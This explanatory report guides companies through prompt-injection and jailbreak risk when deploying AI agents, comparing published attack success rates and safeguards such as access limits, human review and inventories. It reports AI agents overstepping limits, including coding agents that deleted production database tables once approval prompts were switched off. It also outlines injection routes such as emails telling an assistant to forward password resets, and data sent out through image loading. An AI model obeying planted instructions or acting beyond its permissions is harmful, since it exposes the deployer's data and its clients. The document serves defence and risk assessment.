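OpenAI tests its models with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. In figures from August 2026, direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as emails or web pages, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average. The rates of indirect attack success for two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, were slightly lower, at 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in use.

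For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate may be lower than the remaining 8.5 per cent, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker, and the classifiers OpenAI runs around the model may block some harmful answers. OpenAI says its internal and external jailbreak testing also showed an improvement, including over longer interactions.

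The Google figure in the table comes from Gray Swan's benchmark, as do the first two rows' attacks.

| Model | Test | Protection in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, fixed attacks | General filters, none specific to prompt injection | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | The same benchmark | Whatever Google's public service includes | 9.2% within 15 attempts |
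| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios | General filters and probes | 2.05% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | OpenAI's test environments | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests | Not directly comparable with the rows above | 8.5% of requests not refused |

Fable 5.1's lower attack success rate (2.05 per cent, against 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol) does not establish that it is the safer model. The two rates come from different attackers on different tasks, and one attacker may be better than the other. Without the probes, Fable 5.1's rate is 9.26 per cent, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

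Only the first two rows support a comparison between developers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest of the other companies' models on that benchmark, and most of the rest scored between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, possibly with extra safeguards. Such safeguards would have improved the models' scores, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in recent competitions, because attackers had tailored some of the attacks to them. The overall score for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 covers a different mix of tasks because it excludes the graphical-interface scenarios, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred.

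The lead is therefore credible for these attacks. It may not hold against an attacker who adapts to each model, since Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 changed places.

### When the target changes after the test

Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a new version on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after the system card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Customers can see a change of name, but silent changes to a hosted model are harder to notice. After a silent change, the published rate describes a version that is no longer in use. Even at launch, the claude.ai results may not have matched the product exactly, because Anthropic ran those tests with a "near-final" version of the system prompt.

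Downloadable models change less. A company that keeps its own copy of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 knows which weights it is running. If it rents the model from a host, the host can still change the settings or add a filter.

Tests also change. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained programming environment in February, even without safeguards. Seven months later, Shade succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts against the newer Fable 5.1. That doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse, because the scenarios may have become harder and the attacker stronger. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark has grown, and Anthropic's September results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, more than a third of the total. A trend is meaningful only if the tester runs the old and new models through the same version of the test, as Anthropic did for the models in its September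 tables.

### What a published rate should state

A deployer can use an attack success rate only if it can tell how closely the test resembles its own system. The table lists the minimum information needed to judge this, with AVID's first Kimi-K2 report as an example.

| What the publisher should state | AVID-2026-R0165 |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and date of the test | Model, host and date of the report |
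| Settings, system prompt and tools | Missing |
| Safeguards in place, and whether another model may answer | Missing |
| Where the attacks come from, and whether the attacker adapts | The name of the garak probe |
| What counts as success, who or what judges it, and how often the judge is wrong | The name of the detector, without its error rate |
| Number of different prompts or scenarios, attempts at each, and successes | 256 attempts and 55 passes, without the number of different prompts |
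| Share of prompts or scenarios with at least one success | Missing |
| A confidence interval, or an upper bound if no attack succeeded | Missing |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Anyone with the raw counts can calculate a rough interval, and garak's code is public, so a deployer can look up the probe and the detector or run them again. Nobody outside the supplier can reconstruct a hosted product's settings and safeguards on the day of a test, so those are the first details to ask the supplier for, along with a promise to announce changes.

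## Choosing where to deploy a model with known weaknesses

A model that fails against one attack in a hundred may be fine for summarising press releases but a bad choice for running a payments inbox, where a successful attacker can do far more damage. Deployers therefore have to combine public information about a model with facts about their own plans, many of which no database could contain.

### From a product name to a decision

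Before searching for weaknesses, a company should write down what it wants the model to do and how much loss it could accept. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which told organisations in August 2026 to decide how much autonomy an AI agent needs, and what risk they will accept, before choosing controls. A team that sets its risk limit after building the agent will be tempted to set it just above whatever risk remains.

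The decision itself then takes six steps.

| Step | Public sources | What only the deployer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the exact model, product and version | Supplier's documentation; product fields in CVE records | What it has installed, which features are on, how it reaches the model |
| 2. Collect known weaknesses | CVE and NVD; supplier notices; AVID; CERT/CC notes; developers' system cards | Results of its own tests; private notices from suppliers |
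| 3. Find the weaknesses an attacker could reach | CVE descriptions and CVSS vectors; MITRE ATLAS | Who can put text in front of the model; its data, tools and permissions |
| 4. Estimate likelihood and harm | KEV; EPSS; published attack success rates; AI Incident Database | How many hostile inputs arrive, what the data is worth, what it can undo |
| 5. Add safeguards | Supplier fixes; ATLAS mitigations; government guidance | Whether they work in its own setup, and what they cost |
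| 6. Deploy, narrow the use, postpone or decline | Government advice on suitable uses | The benefit, the alternatives and the loss it can bear |

Step 1 can be slow for a chatbot bought from a supplier. If the supplier won't name the model and libraries inside it, the deployer can't look up their vulnerability records and should assume the product has the weaknesses common to all language models.

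Step 3 usually removes the most entries. A flaw in a server's login page matters little if only two administrators can reach the server. For learned behaviour, exposure depends on who can write something the model will read. Alhajjar and colleagues identify several major points of exposure, including the context window (all the text a model is processing) and the systems that retrieve documents for the model. An email assistant is exposed through attachments, calendar invitations and old messages as well as new mail. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents. A team could use it as a checklist, though its terms may change after the comment period ends on 18 December.

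The team returns to step 3 for each safeguard in step 5, because a filter or gateway can have its own weaknesses, as AVID's reports on guardrails show.

At step 6, the company deploys if the remaining risk is within the limit it set at the start. To narrow the use, it removes a tool, a data source or a group of users, and repeats steps 3 to 5. Postponing makes sense if the company can name what it is waiting for, such as a patch or a test result; otherwise it amounts to declining. Declining is right when even the narrowest useful version exceeds the risk limit, or when something simpler would do the job. OWASP wants AIVSS scores to inform similar decisions about agents already in use, such as whether to keep using them, limit their features or discontinue them.

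### Untrusted content, private data and a way out

For prompt injection, three facts about a deployment matter more than almost anything in a database. The programmer Simon Willison, who named the attack, set them out in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
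- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An agent with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. In Willison's example, a stranger emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages. Removing any one capability prevents the attack, but it is easy to overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. A tool that loads an image from a web address, or only shows a link for the user to click, can pass stolen information to an attacker.

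Willison collected dozens of such cases in commercial products. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. They can't do this for combinations of tools that customers assemble themselves, such as one that reads mail, another that opens files and a third that posts to the web. None of these tools has to be faulty, so the danger may have no CVE record and nobody to issue a patch.

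Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), inspired partly by Willison's list, is meant to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: untrusted inputs, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should use another reliable check. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's list because it covers attackers who want to delete a file or make a payment as well as those who steal data.

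Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The last column of the table is an assessment of what the user would lose under each restriction.

| Property removed | How Email-Bot changes | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | It ignores most new contacts |
| Private data | It works without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | It can't help with a real inbox |
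| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Someone has to check drafts to everyone else |

The option in the third row is the most practical for most companies. Trusted senders are also less safe than they sound, because an attacker can take over a friend's account.

An agent may change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to last for the rest of the session, because any hidden instructions from the web are still in the agent's context. Memory that an agent keeps between sessions can carry such instructions into later ones, so a company should treat that memory as untrusted if the agent has ever saved anything from outside.

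An agent can satisfy the rule and still be unsafe. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that users may approve an action without reading it. For example, an assistant that only summarises emails from strangers for the finance team can't send money, but it can repeat a false claim that a supplier has new bank details.

A stricter way to decide which access to remove is to lower a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it is processing. David C took this principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista and included it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. For example, while an agent reads a stranger's email, it can do only what the company would let that stranger do. This would rule out many of the tasks people want agents for, and according to The Record, the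 proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### One model in three uses

Suppose a company wants to use the same version of one model for three jobs.

| Use | Untrusted content | Private data | Power to send or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summariser | Only in documents from outside | Yes | None, if it can't load images or show live links |
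| Public help desk with read-only data | Every question | Depends on the data | It replies to whoever asked |
| Email agent that reads files and sends messages | Every email from a stranger | Yes | Yes |

The summariser is the easiest to approve. If the company switches off images and links, the model's output stays on an employee's screen. A planted instruction could still distort a summary, so employees should check the original before they act on anything important.

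Read-only access prevents the help desk from changing data but not from leaking it, so the help desk may be less safe than it sounds. The attacker can be the user, who would receive any leaked data in the reply. If the help desk can read only product manuals, it has nothing private to leak, and the worst outcome is probably an embarrassing answer. If it can read customer accounts, ordinary software should restrict each session to the records of the logged-in customer. An injection by that customer would then reveal only what they could already see.

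The email agent has all three features, and the usual ways of removing one would also remove much of what the company wants from the agent.

### Government advice on suitable uses

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into using its authority on their behalf. Organisations can make an attack less likely or less damaging, but some risk remains. If that risk is unacceptable for a system's security, he writes, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

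David C suggests judging the impact by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the email agent's tools, a stranger could open the company's files and write to its clients from the company's own address. A company that cannot accept that outcome should not rely on the model to prevent it.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance with a stricter rule. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The email agent clearly fails this test if the files are sensitive. A help desk that only answers from product manuals would probably pass. The guidance also suggests considering other solutions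 for repetitive work, such as dropping low-value processes.

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having people, not the agent, decide which ones need approval. A deployer can then set rules for each kind of action instead of accepting or rejecting the whole agent. For example, the email agent might sort messages into folders by itself but need permission to send an attachment to a new address.

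A dull task can still be risky. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

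The agencies' guidance is not entirely consistent. They advise restricting agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which such agents would rarely take. They evidently expect some organisations to give agents riskier tasks than they advise.

The NCSC's August advice is mainly for organisations that deploy AI agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC wants organisations to document "red lines" that an agent must not cross, and to back up written instructions with technical controls. It also wants them to add safeguards beyond those built into the model where the consequences of failure would be more than they can accept.

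Turner also reports that the NCSC distinguishes people who approve actions beforehand from people who watch and can intervene. The difference is important for the email agent because someone who is watching may stop a second message to an attacker but can't recall the first.

An NCSC blog post, reproduced in New Business, gives a shorter test: an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Taken literally, the requirement to understand would exclude almost every current agent, since the same agencies describe agents' decisions as opaque. Containment is easier to check, because a team can try to make the agent open a forbidden folder and see whether the software stops it.

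### What the email agent might cost

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The company receives 200 hostile emails a year, meaning emails with instructions aimed at the agent. One per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the company £50,000.

Expected yearly loss = hostile emails × success rate × loss per success

= 200 × 0.01 × £50,000 = £100,000

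If people review outgoing messages and stop 80 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded, the expected loss falls to £20,000. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates. The figures in its last column are based on the assumption that attacks succeed or fail independently.

| Success rate | Successes a year, no review | Expected loss, no review | Expected loss, with review | Chance of at least one loss a year, with review |
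|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | £10,000 | £2,000 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1 | £50,000 | £10,000 | 18% |
| 1% | 2 | £100,000 | £20,000 | 33% |
| 2% | 4 | £200,000 | £40,000 | 55% |
| 5% | 10 | £500,000 | £100,000 | 87% |

The loss in the bottom row is fifty times the loss in the top row, and the uncertainty about the rate can be at least that large. Anthropic's two tests of Claude Fable 5.1 gave success rates that differed by more than a factor of fifty.

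If the company is unsure of the rate, it should average the possible rates, weighted by their probability, instead of using the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. The average is 0.59 per cent, which gives an expected loss of £59,000 without review, compared with £10,000 using only the most likely rate.

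The other inputs are uncertain too. The number of hostile emails will probably rise if attackers learn that they work. The 80 per cent figure depends on reviewers, who may stop paying attention after a few hundred harmless messages. The company can measure how many attacks the reviewers catch by adding harmless simulated attacks to the queue.

### The cost of not deploying

Expected loss is of little use unless compared with the benefit. In this example, the email agent is assumed to save staff time worth £120,000 a year after its running costs, and review to cost £30,000. The company could also build a narrower agent that writes only to colleagues, leaving staff to answer outsiders themselves. This version is assumed to save £80,000, and it loses nothing to this kind of attack because software blocks every outside address and every other way out of the company. The table shows the average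 yearly gain compared with having no agent.

| Success rate | Full agent, no review | Full agent, with review | Colleagues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £110,000 | £88,000 | £80,000 |
| 0.5% | £70,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| 1% | £20,000 | £70,000 | £80,000 |
| 2% | −£80,000 | £50,000 | £80,000 |
| 5% | −£380,000 | −£10,000 | £80,000 |

On these figures, the company would be £80,000 a year worse off with no agent than with the narrow one. Refusal can also carry risks that a budget doesn't show. Staff without an approved tool may paste private mail into one that nobody has checked, and people send confidential files to the wrong address even when no AI is involved. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs trying to avoid both errors by restraining agents that have too many privileges while keeping them useful.

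The comparison also limits what the company should spend to make the full agent safe. If no injection ever succeeded, the full agent would be worth £120,000 a year without review, only £40,000 more than the narrow version. If the extra tests, filters and monitoring cost more than £40,000 a year, the company should keep the narrow version, even if those measures work perfectly.

The choice between the full and narrow agents depends on whether the rate is above or below about 0.5 per cent. A company would need about 600 independent attempts without a success to be reasonably confident that the rate is below that level. A company that hasn't run such a test can start with the narrow agent and lose little by waiting to deploy the full one. The joint guidance similarly recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases.

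### A limit that doesn't depend on the average

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the full agent without review comes out best in the table, but deploying it would be a mistake if one attack could ruin the company.

At the 1 per cent rate, two attacks succeed each year. If one successful attack in a thousand exposes the entire client archive, at a cost of £20 million, the expected annual loss rises by 2 × 0.001 × £20 million, or £40,000. This is less than the £100,000 expected from ordinary attacks, but a firm with £5 million in reserves can't pay a £20 million bill. It therefore has a 0.2 per cent chance of being ruined each year, or about 2 per cent over ten years. If it closes, it also loses the savings it would have made in the remaining years.

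Averages also don't show who bears the loss. The firm saves staff time, but its clients suffer if their medical or legal records become public, and compensation can't make those records private again.

A firm can deal with unlikely but severe attacks separately, by setting a fixed limit on the harm they can do. It might decide, for example, that no single hostile message may be able to cause more than £500,000 of damage or any irreversible harm to a client, however unlikely. It would then keep the client archive out of the agent's reach, cap the number of files the agent can open in a session, and withhold permission to delete anything. The firm can check that it meets this limit without knowing the attack success rate.

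To set the limit properly, the firm has to know everything the agent can reach. The NCSC calls this the agent's "blast radius" and includes the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that the agent could use. The limit should also cover all copies of the agent together. If one email reaches copies of the agent in a thousand inboxes, a cap of £500,000 per inbox allows losses of up to £500 million.

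People can imagine a path from almost any use of AI to a catastrophe, so a fixed limit could forbid everything. David C's test is a reasonable way to prevent that. The firm can ask what an attacker could do directly with the agent's tools, and ignore harms that would need a long series of further accidents.

### Limit access, trust the tests or stay out

Security experts disagree about how to handle the remaining risk. Some think a deployer should assume an attacker will take control of the model, and limit what the model can do. The main argument is that no test covers every wording of an attack, while a rule in ordinary software that blocks outside addresses doesn't depend on the wording or the model. Willison is deeply suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade".

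However, companies overlook ways a model can get past access limits, and the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. Access limits also don't stop people from believing a misleading answer.

One argument for relying on measured robustness is that companies already accept a similar risk with employees. They give employees access to email although some will fall for a fraudulent message, and they manage the risk with training, monitoring and spending limits. If tests show that a model is rarely fooled, a ban on outside messages may cost more than it saves. In the example, at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the deployer gives up £30,000 a year by choosing the narrow agent. Anthropic has shown this kind of confidence in its own product, Claude Code. Willison notes that it made "auto mode", in which Claude Code asks for permission less often, the default on several plans.

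Monitoring strengthens the case because attackers usually need to refine their attempts. David C points out that failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. If no fixed set of protections can be complete, a company will need to monitor its models whatever other protections it uses.

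The comparison with employees is imperfect because copies of a model share its weaknesses, whereas a fraudulent email that fools one employee may not fool the next. Tests are also unreliable for judging a particular deployment. The joint guidance says that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". That is too pessimistic about comparing two models on the same test, but fair about predicting how often strangers' emails will fool one company's agent.

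Others would keep models out of some uses altogether. For example, an agent that reads incoming invoices and can approve payments of any size needs all three risk features, and restricting its access would defeat its purpose. People asked to confirm its payments may start clicking "yes" out of habit, and even if attacks rarely succeed, attackers who keep trying will eventually commit a large fraud. A ban on the whole category is also easier to maintain than a set of permissions, which the agencies warn can gradually expand.

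The strongest objection to banning an agent from approving invoices is that clerks may approve more fraudulent ones than the agent would. A company should therefore measure how often its staff make this mistake. In many cases it can keep most of the agent's benefit by letting the model read the invoice and prepare the payment, while ordinary software checks the account number and a person authorises large sums.

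Most companies should set access limits first, since these don't depend on an uncertain attack success rate. They can then reasonably use measured robustness to choose between models, and to relax a limit where the damage would be small and reversible. A ban makes sense where the company can't cap the damage without making the agent useless.

### Models that few people have tested

A company that compares models by counting their known weaknesses may choose the one that nobody has examined. For example, Kimi-K2 has dozens of garak reports in AVID. A model with none could be more secure or much less secure, and AVID contains no evidence either way.

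The same problem can arise with test results. Suppose testers attacked model A 10,000 times and succeeded 100 times, but attacked model B only 50 times and never succeeded. The measured success rate is 1 per cent for model A and zero for model B, but 50 independent attempts without a success are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

One simple way to allow for small samples is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the record:

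Estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

This gives about 1.0 per cent for model A and 1.9 per cent for model B. In the email example without review, the expected losses would be about £101,000 and £192,000, so model B looks worse despite its clean record. The rule assumes that every rate was equally likely before the test, which is rarely realistic. A company with good data on similar models should start from that data, which might lower its estimate for B. Either way, 50 attempts are too few to justify treating B's rate as zero.

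Popular models attract attackers as well as testers, so criminals may put less effort into attacking an obscure model with few users. The obscure model could lose this advantage if it becomes popular, and the advantage is weak against someone who has chosen a particular company as a target. Some jailbreaks also work on many suppliers' models, so attackers may not need to study the obscure one.

Counting weaknesses also favours developers that disclose less. A developer that publishes hundreds of pages of test results gives customers more failures to find than one that publishes nothing. If customers respond by choosing the one that publishes nothing, other developers will have a reason to publish less. Customers can counter this by asking every supplier for the same details of its tests and treating a refusal as missing evidence rather than a clean record.

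The best remedy is to run the same attacks on both models in a copy of the planned setup, with harmless files and a dummy mail account. A few hundred varied attempts won't prove that either model is safe, but they can reveal a large difference between them. If the company can't test model B, it should base its calculation on the weakest comparable model it has figures for, and give B no more access than it would give that model.

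## Keeping a deployment decision up to date

A company that approves an email agent is approving one version of a model with one set of tools, and both will change. Someone may also publish an attack on a weakness that was there from the start. The company can respond to such news only if it knows which model version and tools it is running. It also helps to decide in advance which news should prompt a review of the approval.

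### An inventory that can match a report

Software suppliers often keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and other AI parts. A deployer needs a few more entries, because how dangerous a weakness is depends heavily on access that only the deployer has granted. The table shows useful entries for the email agent.

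| Inventory entry | A report it could match |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version, settings and access route | A jailbreak that works on one version only |
| Libraries and servers, with version numbers | A CVE in LiteLLM or Langflow |
| Filters and gateways | A way around a guardrail product |
| Tools and plug-ins, with the accounts they use | A malicious release of a plug-in |
| Data sources, and who can write to each | An injection hidden in calendar invitations |
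| Supplier's security contact, and the employee responsible | A notice that needs an answer |

Matching a report to an inventory often fails because of names. Participants at an October 2025 workshop said the field for affected products may be both the most critical and the most misunderstood in a CVE record, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). More than 85 per cent of CNAs supply full severity scores and weakness types, but fewer supply software identifiers and patch details.

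One partial remedy is the package URL (PURL), a standard address for a software package, used mainly for open-source software. If a CVE record and an SBOM contain the same PURL, a scanner can match them directly instead of inferring that two names refer to the same package. The CVE Program reports that Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended this approach at the July 2026 forum. A PURL in a CVE record can't include a version, so the scanner still needs accurate version ranges. PURLs also can't identify a hosted model, because it has no package.

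A deployer that buys a finished chatbot depends on the supplier for a list of its components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) from December 2027, but not to give it to customers. A deployer that wants one should ask for it in the contract.

### Is the product affected?

A chatbot that contains a vulnerable library isn't necessarily exploitable, because it may never use the faulty part. A supplier can clarify this with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice that gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Suppliers can publish VEX statements in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for security notices.

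Alex Kreilein of the security company Qualys argued at the workshop that these statements shorten the time it takes to fix vulnerabilities, because customers can sort them automatically. Participants replied that suppliers can implement VEX and CSAF in different ways, which makes a standard approach difficult. The CVE Program was also preparing a pilot in which suppliers would add information about their own products to another organisation's CVE record. Its organisers worried about too much data and contradictory entries from suppliers.

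A VEX statement describes the product as the supplier ships it, so "not affected" may no longer be true if the deployer has added a plug-in that uses the faulty part of a library. The status can also hide a disagreement about words, as DeepSeek's did in CERT/CC's note on jailbreaks. A deployer should therefore look for the reason behind the status, such as "the product does not include this component".

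VEX is much less useful for learned behaviour. Nearly every product that lets a model read strangers' text would be marked "affected" by prompt injection and would stay that way. For such products, an ordinary notice from the supplier about new safeguards or a changed model is more informative. The deployer should have these notices sent to a shared mailbox, so that someone still receives them if an employee leaves.

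### Hosted models that change without notice

An inventory may list the correct model name for months while the supplier changes the model's default settings, filters or standing instructions. These changes may not result in a CVE record or VEX statement. A changed default caused some of Gray Swan's test results to be mislabeled.

A deployer can avoid some unexpected changes by choosing a dated version of a model, if the supplier offers one. But the supplier may still change the filters around that version, and will eventually retire it. The deployer can also record the model identifier returned with each answer, if the interface provides one. It can ask in the contract for notice of changes to the model, its defaults, its safeguards and any other model that may answer instead.

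The remaining option is to rerun a fixed set of harmless attacks at regular intervals and compare the results. This catches large changes far more easily than small ones. If the attack success rate jumps from 1 to 10 per cent, a deployer who makes a little over 100 independent attempts before the change and as many after it has about a four in five chance of detecting the jump, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If the rate only doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent, the deployer needs about 2,300 attempts each time for the same chance.

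A weekly test at that threshold will also produce two or three false alarms a year. A sensible response to a first alarm is to repeat the test and, if the agent can do serious damage, to restrict it until the second result arrives. The deployer should also add new attacks to the test over time and keep the old set for comparison.

### Events that should reopen a decision

A deployer can decide in advance how to respond to each kind of news. The table uses the email agent as its example, but most of the responses would suit other agents.

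| Event | First response | Possible new decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | Rerun the saved attacks and some normal tasks, before switching if possible | Stay on the old version or reduce access |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Check whether it now combines outside content, private data and a way to send data out | Require approval for the new action, or refuse the tool |
| The agent gets a new data source | Find out who can write to it and what private data it holds | Exclude part of the source, or remove another capability |
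| Someone publishes an attack | Compare it with the inventory and try a harmless version on a test copy | Block the route the attack uses, or narrow the task |
| Evidence appears that attackers are using a flaw | Patch or disconnect the product, then look for intruders | Keep it offline until both jobs are done |
| The agent causes or suffers an incident | Suspend it, save the logs and revoke its credentials | Restart with less access, or retire it |

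Deployers can easily underestimate the effect of adding tools and data sources because the model itself hasn't changed. For instance, the colleagues-only agent in the earlier cost example would no longer be safe from data theft if someone let it load images from the web. Adding a shared calendar can matter just as much, because it may give the agent both private data and text written by strangers.

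A deployer mainly needs to know whether a published attack depends on something it can remove. If the attack needs a plug-in that the deployer doesn't use, the deployer can note this and take no further action. If the attack relies on a general weakness in how models read text and the deployer can't test it, it is safer to assume that some version of it will work. The deployer should then ask what the attacker would gain.

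A full review after every update isn't realistic for a tool like Codex, which has averaged more than two releases a day. An automatic test can cover routine releases, and a person can review a release if the results get worse or it adds a new capability. A scheduled review date is still useful even if nothing seems to happen, because permissions and the number of users can grow without anyone announcing it.

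Someone also needs the authority to switch the agent off. If the security team needs a manager's approval to do this, the company should arrange before an incident how the team can get it at night.

### A register of the deployer's own weaknesses

A company may deal with each of these events properly and still leave a dangerous combination of settings in place, one that no public database will contain. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, propose that deployers keep their own records of such cases, which they call "agentic posture vulnerabilities". An agent's posture is its arrangement of tools, credentials, approval settings and monitoring.

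Their example comes from a real but anonymous organisation. Three developers on one team used coding agents and had turned off the approval request before each command because it interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials for production databases, the ones behind live systems. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran commands that deleted tables in production databases.

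The tables were temporary ones that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild. Reviewers found that the deletions were authorised and that no production data was lost, so the organisation didn't class them as security incidents. But no control distinguished temporary tables from critical ones, so an agent could have deleted a critical table during another debugging task.

Salomon and colleagues count a posture as a vulnerability if it meets all four of these conditions:

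1. The combination of access and controls persists beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds what the agent is authorised to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for the organisation to govern the agent's power.

These conditions don't require an attacker or a faulty product, so the result would not get a CVE identifier. Salomon and colleagues say that ordinary product defects should still get one. They cite CVE-2025-55284, a defect in Claude Code's confirmation step that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.4. Such a patch does little to protect a developer who has switched confirmations off.

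The proposed record has eight parts. The table applies them to the coding agents, following the example that Salomon and colleagues give.

| Part of the record | Coding agents with production access |
|---|---|
| Identity and class | Agents can change production databases without a check |
| Exposure period and scope | Three configurations, from when approvals were first off and production access was available |
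| Basis for judging what is authorised | The debugging task, and whether anyone explicitly asked for changes in production |
| What the agent can do, and the gap | Delete or alter production tables using inherited credentials |
| Evidence | Agent settings, session and database logs, and the two deletions |
| Owner and status | Named owners; either a fix or a time-limited acceptance of the risk |
| Remedy | Read-only access by default, temporary extra access, and separate authorisation for changes to production tables |
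| Proof of closure | A new test of every affected configuration |

The last part is probably the most useful. A security team could write an alert for the delete command and close the case, but the agents could still damage the database with a different command. The case is ready to close only when the agents can no longer make unauthorised changes in production. A time limit on accepted risk is also sensible, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

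The fourth condition is difficult to judge because a missing check counts only if the task and environment require one, and the published account doesn't establish what rules this organisation had. Read literally, the definition could mean that a company with few rules has fewer vulnerabilities to record than a careful one. A company can avoid this by listing, before it starts the register, the actions that always need a check. It may also struggle to list everything an agent can do, since some agents find new credentials or pass work to other agents as they run.

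The evidence for the proposal is slight. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, and they offer one anonymised case whose records are confidential. They acknowledge that one case can't show how common the problem is. They also hypothesise that their method would lead to more confirmed repairs and shorter exposure than handling alerts alone, but this still needs to be tested. The eight parts are still a good template, and a company could add them to an existing risk register without adopting the new term.

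### Who must tell whom under EU law

The law already requires some companies to report weaknesses and incidents, but many of these reports go only to regulators. The two most important EU laws on this are at very different stages.

The AI Act's main duties here concern "high-risk" systems. These include some systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that sorts a company's general email would usually not be high-risk. The Act calls an organisation a "provider" if it develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

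*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the level of cybersecurity the provider tested, known circumstances that could affect it, and the maintenance and software updates the system needs. They must also describe any changes the provider had planned at the system's first conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. This information would fill several gaps in a deployer's inventory, but Article 13 doesn't expressly require a new notice each time someone discovers a weakness.

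The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

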